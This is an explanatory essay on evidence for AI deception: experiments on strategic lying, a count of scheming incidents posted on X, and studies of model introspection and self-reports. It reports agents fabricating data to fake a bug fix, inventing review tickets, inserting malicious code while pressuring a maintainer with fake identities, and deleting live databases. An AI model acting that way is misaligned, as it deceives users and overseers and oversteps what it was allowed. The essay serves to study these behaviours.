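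Smith and colleagues explain why researchers rely so heavily on fictional scenarios. Companies train their models to act as honest assistants, and it has been hard to get this character to deceive anyone. A fictional scenario makes deception easier to produce, but the model may then be following an instruction to play a deceptive character. This concern holds even if role play doesn't explain everything a chatbot produces.

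Summerfield and colleagues also suggest replacing the menacing story with a harmless one. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and it sometimes recommends the second. Nobody would be alarmed, though many experiments on AI misbehaviour have the same structure of two conflicting goals. If a model departed from its instructions just as often in both stories, the menacing story would have added nothing to the evidence.

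An actor who plays a thief and takes real wallets from the audience has still stolen them. Likewise, a model that made the insider trade with a real account would have made a real trade, even if it was playing a role. So role play weakens the case that the model would behave this way elsewhere, but it wouldn't make the behaviour harmless.

### Two coins

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, shows how a system can look deceptive by chance. Shkolnikov describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it will trade and not admit it. Someone who judged only by the outcome would call the system deceitful in those cases, but the second coin flip doesn't depend on the trade or on what the user would believe.

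Chance also affects what a language model writes, because the software draws each token at random. Shkolnikov tested this with two models whose weights anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave them factual records and asked questions about them, such as whether a log with seven warnings had more than five. In many cases the software's settings ruled out the less likely answer before the draw. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, even though the models could still assign a higher probability to the true one.

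The user still gets a false answer, so this doesn't excuse the product. It does mean that researchers should check which answer a model's scores favoured, not only which one came out. Even a preference for a false answer isn't enough, since the model may simply be wrong. Shkolnikov therefore separates false reports that pay from those that don't:

| What happened | Scores favour admitting a trade | Scores favour denying a trade |
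|---|---|---|
| The model traded and made a gain | True report | False report that protects the gain |
| The model did not trade | False report with no advantage | True report |

If a model falsely denies a trade to protect a gain more often than it falsely confesses to one for no advantage, the reason may be the gain, or the model may tend to answer "no" to everything. To rule out the second explanation, researchers have to word the question both ways, so that hiding the trade sometimes requires a "yes".

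### What Amy already knows

Shkolnikov then returned to the stock-trading story and varied what the manager, Amy, knew. In one version, her only information about where the trade came from was in the report. In the other, she had already seen the message containing the tip, so a denial could hardly mislead her. He kept the payoff neutral and measured how strongly the models favoured concealing the tip.

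The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma when Amy didn't know, and 13 points higher for Qwen. We would expect this if the models' answers depended on whether they could mislead her. But the effect also varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with a positive wording, but only 8 points and 1 point with a negative wording. If the models were trying to mislead her, the wording shouldn't matter so much.

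Another test gave the models the explicit aim of maximising quarterly returns. Adding this aim increased Gemma's preference for concealing the tip by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models were pursuing the aim, it should have reduced their preference for concealment when concealment forfeited the gains. They may have been producing what a profit-driven trader typically says, without working out what would be profitable here. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because his checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short of his standard.

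Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the model a goal and a reason to hide the tip with one that also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. The added instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that giving models a reason to deceive isn't the same as giving them a strategy, but he doesn't rule out that they can invent one.

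Shkolnikov argues that none of these experiments, including his own, shows that a deceptive aim originated in the model, since it could have come from the prompt or the training text. That is a fair point about how independent the model is, but a salesman who invents a story to meet his employer's target is still deceiving his customers. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows someone else to supply the objective.

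### Games in which a false message can pay

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in games where a player could gain by misleading the other, without telling the models to mislead anyone. Each player chose A or B. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

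In one prompt, the model would earn 20 points and Player 1 nothing if both chose A. Suppose the model chooses A but writes "I've decided to choose B." If Player 1 believes this and wants the choices to differ, they will choose A, and the model will earn the 20 points.

Taylor and Bergen ran each version of the game 144 times per model and counted how often a model's message contradicted its choice. Every model did this in at least some versions. Eleven of the 18 did it significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every outcome was worth zero points, but only four did it more often than in Stag Hunt, where both players can get their best result together. Taylor and Bergen report that four models were still sensitive to the payoffs after a correction for the number of comparisons.

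In another version, Player 1 chose before the model sent its message, so the message couldn't affect the outcome. Eleven models sent more false messages when Player 1 hadn't chosen yet. This is closer to evidence of strategic deception than a high rate of false messages would be, because it suggests that what the models wrote depended partly on whether it could affect the outcome.

The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50 per cent. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideal player would also mislead half the time against an equally ideal opponent, who could reverse the messages of someone who always lied. But Shkolnikov's two independent coins would give the same rate. The change in the rate between versions is better evidence, because the coins can't explain it.

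Eight models sent fewer false messages when the prompt included "Remember that lying is morally wrong". GPT-4 Turbo stopped sending them, while Llama 3 70B still sent them fairly often. The models trained to reason at length misreported their choices more than similar models without that training, although Taylor and Bergen can't say whether the training caused this.

The researchers use a functional definition of deception and make no claim about what the models intended. They compare the results to the lure of an angler fish, which attracts prey without the fish needing any idea of what the prey believes. Many of the models tested, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, have since been replaced, so the reported rates don't describe current systems.

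### Lessons from talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on deceptive AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all the sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and studied the recordings. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it repeated a demand for an orange and had no grammatical structure. Nim may simply have learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

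Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI deception has some of the same weaknesses. It often depends on striking anecdotes, lacks proper comparisons, doesn't specify what would count as evidence, and describes results in terms that assume intention. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

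In another study, researchers had a model write positive comments about a company's electric vehicle research, then asked it during an audit to report any unethical requests. It didn't mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. But as Summerfield and colleagues point out, the model may not have classed the request for comments as unethical.

Researchers have also reported that some models evade oversight, and those results raise similar questions about role play and instructions.

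The comparison with apes is a good argument for better experiments, but it doesn't show that models can't deceive. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can mislead people when told to, and say that they want stronger evidence because they take the risks seriously. Some of the criticism doesn't apply to Taylor and Bergen, who set out their hypotheses in advance and compared versions of their games that differed in only one respect. But they tested the models in artificial games, so they couldn't show how often models behave similarly in ordinary use.

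### What users posted

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for scheming outside the laboratory by counting incidents that people posted on the social network X. The report, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, defines "scheming" as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users didn't intend.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and contained an image or a link to a conversation. One language model removed the posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, leaving 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, though the evidence might be partial or the incident minor. After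 merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents with scores of 5 or more.

Not all of the 698 incidents were lies, because the count includes cases in which an AI system openly disobeyed its user. Shaffer Shane and colleagues included these because they consider open disobedience a possible precursor to scheming. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the top-scoring case, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of software. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, which was hostile and manipulative but done in public.

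Other incidents fit the word "deception" better. For months, Grok told a user that human reviewers were considering their edits to an online encyclopedia, and gave ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that didn't exist. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed that it had fixed a bug, then made up data to make the fix appear to work. Common Dreams (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it was hurrying "so you'd stop being angry", though a chatbot's account of its own reasons needs separate evidence.

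Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But companies released several new models and tools for running agents during this period, so more people may have been giving AI systems tasks in which something could go wrong. Without knowing how many conversations took place, nobody can tell from the count how often models deceive people, or whether any given model became more likely to.

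The sample is also unrepresentative. X has many users who work in technology, people are more likely to post dramatic incidents, and many companies don't let employees share their conversations. A screenshot can also be fake, or leave out the instruction that explains a strange reply. Two people rated 52 of the posts to check Claude's scoring, and Claude agreed with their combined scores slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests Claude applied the scale consistently, but all three were judging the same posts, so the check can't show whether the incidents happened as described.

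### Tests of newer models

When OpenAI described its work on GPT-5, it said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin "significantly harmful scheming", which it called a future risk. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described 19 actions by agents during its own tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly maintained software project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who noticed the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

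These agents were working under unusual conditions. Scientific American reports that the institute deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and that some prompts contained mistakes. But some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. This is a serious fault, though not necessarily deception, because an agent can do it without hiding anything.

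The maintainer was a real person, so the incident wasn't a fictional conversation. The fake identities were deceptive in the functional sense, since they could help the agent only if the maintainer believed they were real people. This doesn't show that the agent deceived in the same sense as the poker player, because it may have copied a familiar tactic from its training text. Knowing whether it changed its approach when the maintainer became suspicious would tell us more.

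### Harm does not wait for intention

Someone who loses her work because an agent falsely said it had saved the files is no better off if it didn't mean to mislead her. Scientific American similarly says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". An agent with a broad enough goal and access to real systems can do harm by exploiting gaps in its instructions.

The incidents on X support this. In one, the coding agent Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. In another, an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions and poor judgement may explain the more severe harms better than covert aims do. Companies should therefore fix such faults without waiting for proof of intention.

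Park and colleagues' functional definition suits this purpose because it identifies behaviour that leaves people with false beliefs, without requiring anyone to settle what the model intended. Intention still matters when a company chooses a remedy and checks whether it worked. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure flattery and reduce it with further training. But a model that deceived strategically might recognise the test and behave well until it ended, so a good result would be less reassuring. Shi and colleagues suggest that better training signals can reduce misleading habits, but that reducing strategic deception also requires limits on the goals a model pursues.

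### Evidence that the belief matters

According to Shi and colleagues, before calling deception strategic, researchers would need to establish that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and selects its output for that reason. They define these conditions functionally, so a system could meet them without being conscious.

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. To test for strategic deception, researchers could give it the same failed repair many times and vary what the user knows. In some runs she would have no way to check the repair, and in others she would already have seen the program crash. If the agent claims success equally often in both cases, that suggests it isn't adapting its claim to what she knows, as a strategic deceiver would.

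If the agent claims success less often when the user knows about the crash, the mention of a crash may have made it more careful. So researchers should add runs in which someone else has seen the crash but the user hasn't heard about it. The agent would have the same information about the program, but the user could still believe a false claim. They should also vary how the agent learns what the user knows. The prompt could mention that she was at her desk when the program stopped working, instead of stating that she saw the crash. An agent that responds only to the words "she knows" may have learned a cue, just as Shkolnikov's models reacted strongly to the wording of a question.

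Researchers should also vary what happens when the agent claims success. In some runs, the claim would end the task and earn a good score, while in others it would trigger an inspection that could lower the score. If the agent is misleading the user to get a good score, it should make fewer false claims when they lead to an inspection. Researchers would also need to use ordinary tasks, without a story about a ruthless employee, and confirm that the agent had registered that the repair failed.

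Researchers could then look inside the model for a state that represents what the user believes. Finding one wouldn't be enough to show deception, since an honest assistant also needs to keep track of what people know. But researchers could alter that state so that it represented the user as aware of the crash, while leaving the agent's information about the bug unchanged. If the false claims then stopped in the runs where they had previously benefited the agent, a habit of announcing success would no longer explain them.

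## What a chatbot's apologies and explanations are evidence of

Few users can rerun a conversation or alter a model's activations, so when they catch a falsehood, they usually ask the chatbot why it lied. The coding agent CofounderGPT, which had made up data to make a bug look fixed, told its user, "I didn't think of it as lying when I did it." Grok admitted that it had misled a user for months about human reviewers, and Common Dreams quotes the user as concluding that it did so on purpose.

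A chatbot's apology or explanation for a falsehood is testimony only if it depends on what was happening in the system when the chatbot produced the falsehood, but a chatbot can write a convincing explanation without that connection.

### The number nobody had picked

Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a guessing game. You tell a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and it replies "DONE". A few turns later you ask which number it chose, and it answers "7".

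Suppose you play this game many times with the temperature at zero until the last question, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The text up to that point is then the same in every game, and so is the model's internal state, which depends only on that text and on numbers fixed in training. You then raise the temperature for the final answer and get 7 in one game, 3 in another and 8 in another. The games were identical until the random draw produced those answers, so 7 could not already have been the secret number in one game and 3 in another.

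Shkolnikov's experiment makes it unlikely that every game contained the same secret number and the model usually misreported it. When he told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten options, their later answers ranged over all ten. But when the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, so they could report a secret reliably when there was one.

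Shkolnikov also had the software pick a choice at random and left it in the conversation. The models stuck to that choice about 99 per cent of the time and gave explanations that fitted it. A model can therefore explain why it picked 7 even though a random draw produced the 7. When he supplied a reason along with the choice, the models repeated that reason.

The argument doesn't apply if the model settled on a number in hidden reasoning. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word and told the player it contained no "A". When the player asked it to be completely honest, it answered that it had no word and had been role-playing. This was probably true, but the model could have written it from general knowledge about chatbots, just as people know they have a liver from reading about livers rather than from noticing their own.

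### An excuse and an apology

CofounderGPT also said it had been rushing so that its user would "stop being angry". By then the conversation included his complaints and the invented data, so it could have put together that excuse from them whatever the real cause was.

The excuse could still be partly true. The user's anger was in the text, unlike the number in the guessing game, and may have affected what the agent wrote. Someone could test this by rerunning the task with calmer messages and seeing whether the agent still made up data. Its claim about what it "thought" at the time is harder to check. Researchers would need to measure its internal state while it was producing the false claim, because asking again would only produce more text. They could at least ask for the explanation many times from the same point in the conversation. If the agent blamed haste in one run and a misread log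 in another, the choice of explanation would depend on random sampling, though more than one of them could be partly right.

ChatGPT's apology to Guinzburg made several kinds of claim. OpenAI's records could show whether it had failed to open the Substack essay. Its claim that it usually retrieves Medium posts might have come from its training or instructions, without it checking the conversation. It also called itself "careless and dishonest", a judgement of its own character that logs could not settle.

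How much an apology tells you depends on how readily the chatbot would apologise if it had done nothing wrong:

*odds after apology = odds before × P(apology if unread) / P(apology if read)*.

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot read your essay, and you accuse it of not reading it. If it apologises in response to 95 per cent of true accusations and 60 per cent of false ones, an apology raises the probability that it didn't read the essay from 50 to only 61 per cent. If it apologises in response to just 5 per cent of false accusations, the probability rises to 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but a model that has learned to agree with its users is likely to be closer to the first case.

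### Reasons that leave out the cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to choose "(A)", even when it was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models generally justified their choice with other reasons and didn't mention the bias. It also describes later tests in which researchers put clues to the answer in the question. Models relied on these clues but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. So the reasoning a product displays, like an explanation given afterwards, can omit what influenced the answer.

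People also give inaccurate explanations of their own behavior. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They attributed their choices to the stockings' quality, and almost all denied that position had any effect.

But people also know things about themselves that observers don't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. People can also usually remember a number they secretly picked. Human explanations are therefore unreliable in some cases and good evidence in others, and the same could be true of a model's. Attention lets a model draw on activations from earlier in the conversation as well as reread its own words. Experiments can test whether its reports about itself use those activations.

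### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection in Anthropic's Claude models by planting "thoughts" in them. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations in another conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It had to report the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never falsely reported one.

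Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user demanding an explanation. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, it usually called the word an accident. If he had planted the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, it was more likely to claim the word as its own. Planting the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect, so the model's reply depended partly on its earlier internal state. But when it claimed the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. A single reply can therefore contain both a real report and an invention.

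*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A report must depend on internal information that the input doesn't reveal, and the model must represent its own state as a state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number was too high could be accurate without meeting the second requirement.

Singh and colleagues suspected that models in Lindsey's test were only detecting that something was odd. So they added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both done well on a version of the original test, yet they often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, the models couldn't reliably tell the two alterations apart.

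Singh and colleagues also re-examined the other half of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' work on competing answers, in which models predicted how strongly each answer featured in their own processing. Choosing from three levels, the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48 to 57 per cent of the time, so the models could have done as well without any access to their own states.

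A more recent experiment is harder to explain without introspection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled words and planted a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none". On average, Llama 3.1 8B found the right word 44 per cent of the time, Qwen3 4B 54 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A vague sense that something was odd wouldn't be enough to locate it. The models also did badly when the researchers wrote the concept into the text instead, which suggests they weren't just looking for an out-of-place word.

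However, Zou and colleagues selected the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and the results depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection. The experiment is good evidence that models can sometimes detect a change inside themselves, but it is far from showing that they can say why they misled someone.

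A model's denials can be unreliable too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 per cent of planted concepts at one setting. After the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what the models can detect.

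### Knowing a habit

A model may be better at describing what it tends to do than at explaining a particular reply. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines according to their noise, price and three other features. Each character scored an option by the formula

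*U = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p₅a₅*,

where *a* is a feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *p* is how much the character cares about it. The researchers picked these weights at random and trained the model only on the choices that followed from them. In separate conversations, they then asked it to state the weights.

Early in training, the model's choices matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights matched its choices poorly, at 0.25. The correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. It couldn't have guessed random weights by common sense or inferred them from its earlier choices, so it had learned something about its own behaviour. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but not to report their weights accurately.

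This ability doesn't extend to everything about a model. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes research showing that when a model reports its own temperature setting, its answer follows the style of the text it has just written rather than the actual setting. The same research, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models. A chatbot might therefore be right that it tends to flatter people, yet be unable to tell whether it praised a particular essay for that reason.

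### Training a model to own up

Some researchers train models to admit what they have done. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They tested it on much longer tasks in which its system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

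They measured its honesty with the F1 score,

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*,

where *P* is the share of its admissions that were true and *R* is the share of secret objectives it admitted to. Before the training it admitted to none, for a score of 0. Afterwards it scored 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of the cases where it had no secret objective.

That is an impressive change in willingness to confess, but it shows little about self-knowledge. The objective was written in the system prompt, so the model could look it up, just as Shkolnikov's models could look up the number 8. The model admitted to having the objective whether or not it had acted on it. The training also didn't make the model less likely to pursue the objective.

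OpenAI described a related method in 2025, in which the model answers the user and then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This weakens the incentive to hide faults, but it can't make the model report a fault it didn't detect.

Training can also teach a model to give correct reports that don't depend on the internal signal they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this "causal bypass." For example, a model might learn that people who accuse it are usually right, and so confess whenever someone accuses it. In their experiments, the researchers corrected the problem by altering the internal signals during training.

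Developers can also attach a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has picked up in training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested such a method on seven hidden behaviours and detected all of them. An earlier method missed some and consistently reported the wrong behaviour instead.

### What to check instead

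When a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database, its user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore it. The agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. It was wrong, and *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) uses the case as a warning. Lemkin could check the agent's claim by trying to restore the database, but not by asking the agent again.

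The same goes for most disputes with a chatbot. CofounderGPT's user could run the program and trace where the data came from. Guinzburg could search her essay for the lines ChatGPT quoted. If a chatbot cites a study, the reader can look it up in a library catalogue and check whether it supports the claim.

Logs are especially useful if separate software made them, because they can show whether the chatbot requested a page and what came back. Displayed reasoning is weaker evidence, but it can expose a contradiction. Common Dreams describes a case in which Gemini told a user that it had inferred some personal information, while its reasoning included an instruction to itself not to reveal the source. Someone who saw this would have good reason to distrust the answer, even though the reasoning might not fully explain how Gemini produced it.

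A new conversation can help answer questions of fact because it doesn't contain the earlier claim or the accusation. You can paste in the essay and ask whether it mentions Madonna, without revealing which answer you expect. But the same model may repeat its mistake, and the new conversation has no record of why the old one went wrong.

A chatbot's statements about itself are still useful when they point to a fact you can check or warn you not to rely on an answer. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* advises that a chatbot admitting to low confidence is a good sign that its answer can't be trusted. High confidence is much less informative, because chatbots often express it when they are wrong. Likewise, if a chatbot says it couldn't open your link, you can paste in the text, but if it says it has read every word, it's worth asking for a quotation and looking it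 up.

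## Why readers find understanding and honesty in fluent text

To understand a sentence, a reader usually has to form some idea of who produced it and what they were trying to do. Readers do this automatically and usually assume that the writer is sincere. They don't normally check each thing they read, so looking up a chatbot's quotation takes deliberate effort.

Grice explained part of how this works in 1975. A driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The driver will conclude that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, though the passer-by said neither. He assumes that the passer-by understood his problem and wanted to help, since otherwise the passer-by would have had little reason to mention a garage.

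ChatGPT's apology to Guinzburg invited the same kind of inference. It made a general remark about Medium posts, and a reader can draw a conclusion about Guinzburg's essays from that remark only by assuming that the reply is a relevant and honest answer to her complaint. The reader has then credited ChatGPT with understanding and good faith before asking whether it has either. Bender, Gebru and colleagues would call this an illusion, but knowing how a language model works doesn't stop a reader from drawing the inference.

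People also tend to believe what they are told until something makes them doubt it. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues call this a "truth-default state". Guinzburg began to doubt ChatGPT when its praise didn't mention two topics she expected. If it had happened to mention them, she might have sent the agent whatever ChatGPT recommended.

### "Tell me about boats"

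Joseph Weizenbaum saw how little it takes to prompt these inferences when he built ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and replied using fixed rules, not a language model trained on text. For example, if someone typed "It seems that you hate me", one rule found the words between "you" and "me" and produced "What makes you think I hate you?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it could reply with a stock remark such as "Please go on."

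Weizenbaum made the program imitate a psychotherapist because it could then pass for a tactful therapist even when it knew nothing about the subject. In his 1966 paper, he imagined a patient who says "I went for a long boat ride" and hears "Tell me about boats" in reply. The patient will assume that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that she has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption himself, whether or not it is true.

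In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described how quickly people became emotionally involved with his program ELIZA. Even his secretary did, though she had watched him work on it for months. He was also disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could develop into automatic therapy.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this the "ELIZA effect" in 1995. Writers have used the name for two slightly different mistakes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes it as a tendency to see mental faculties in even simple computers, while Stone and Stojnić describe it as crediting a system with more complicated processes and abilities than it has. Someone can make the second mistake without the first. A man who thinks his satnav knows about this morning's roadworks may be overestimating it without thinking it has a mind.

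ELIZA is still a useful check on arguments about machine minds, because a good argument shouldn't count it as conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applied a range of theories of consciousness to ELIZA, starting from a one in six probability that it was conscious. Under every theory, the probability fell to 3 per cent or less. So people can feel strongly that they are understood even when there is almost no reason to think that anything understands them.

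The ELIZA effect is harder to identify with current chatbots. A user who thought ELIZA could summarise a contract was wrong, but someone who thinks a recent chatbot can do so may be right. Users of recent chatbots are more usually mistaken about what the chatbot could do or did on a particular occasion, such as whether it opened a link.

People have these reactions even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues had participants work with a computer and then rate its performance. Participants gave kinder ratings when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. Yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

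### What people credit ChatGPT with

In July 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 per cent allowed some possibility of conscious experience and 33 per cent allowed none. More frequent users of such tools tended to give higher ratings. According to Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, the researchers had expected the opposite.

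The headline overstates the result, because the 67 per cent includes everyone who answered 2 or more. The average rating was only about 26. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 people a year later in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. This time 57 per cent allowed some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, but half of the participants gave a rating of 6 or less. Most people were unwilling to rule consciousness out, which is different from thinking that ChatGPT is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that such an answer may not express a real belief, since people can endorse a sentence without being convinced of it.

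The second study also tested whether people who credit ChatGPT with a mind take more of its advice. Participants had to say which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. They then saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their answer. The advice really came from people who had done the same quiz earlier, so the researchers knew how accurate it was. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

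Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated its intelligence higher were more likely to switch to its answer, while those who rated its experience higher were slightly less likely to. People who thought ChatGPT was conscious reported trusting it more in general, but there was strong evidence that they did not follow its advice more, so what people say about trust can differ from what they do.

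The study used a quiz about populations, and a chatbot that seems to have feelings might be more persuasive about a divorce or an illness. The study also measured a correlation, so it can't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent causes people to take its advice. But it suggests that the belief that matters most for factual questions is that the chatbot knows the answer, and warnings about machine consciousness don't address that belief.

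When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. But the advice was right only about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants were, so switching left their scores almost unchanged. Participants who happened to get better advice didn't follow it noticeably more often, and nobody became much warier over the 40 questions.

People also seem to expect certainty from machines. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants. In the first, participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated both sets of choices, so the two were equally accurate and fast, but participants thought the robot was more confident.

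The same thing happened with general knowledge questions, though the difference was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. When the researchers changed what participants believed about each agent's ability, their judgements of its confidence changed too. So readers may find confidence in a chatbot's answer partly because they expected it.

### The calibration gap

A model's scores for possible answers contain some information about which answers are likely to be right. Readers don't see these scores and have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of this information readers miss.

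The researchers put multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and law to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short-answer trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities of its tokens. For instance, if a model chose option C and had given it a probability of 46 per cent, its confidence in C was 46 per cent. The model then explained its answer, and participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The main experiments had 301 participants in total.

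Steyvers and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways. One was calibration error. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

*error = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share correct|*,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a reader gives 90 per cent to ten answers, of which six are right, and 50 per cent to another ten, of which five are right. Her error is 30 points for the first group and zero for the second, so it is 15 points overall. In all three experiments with ordinary explanations, readers had a much larger error than the models. With multiple-choice questions, the main reason was that readers thought the models were right more often than they were.

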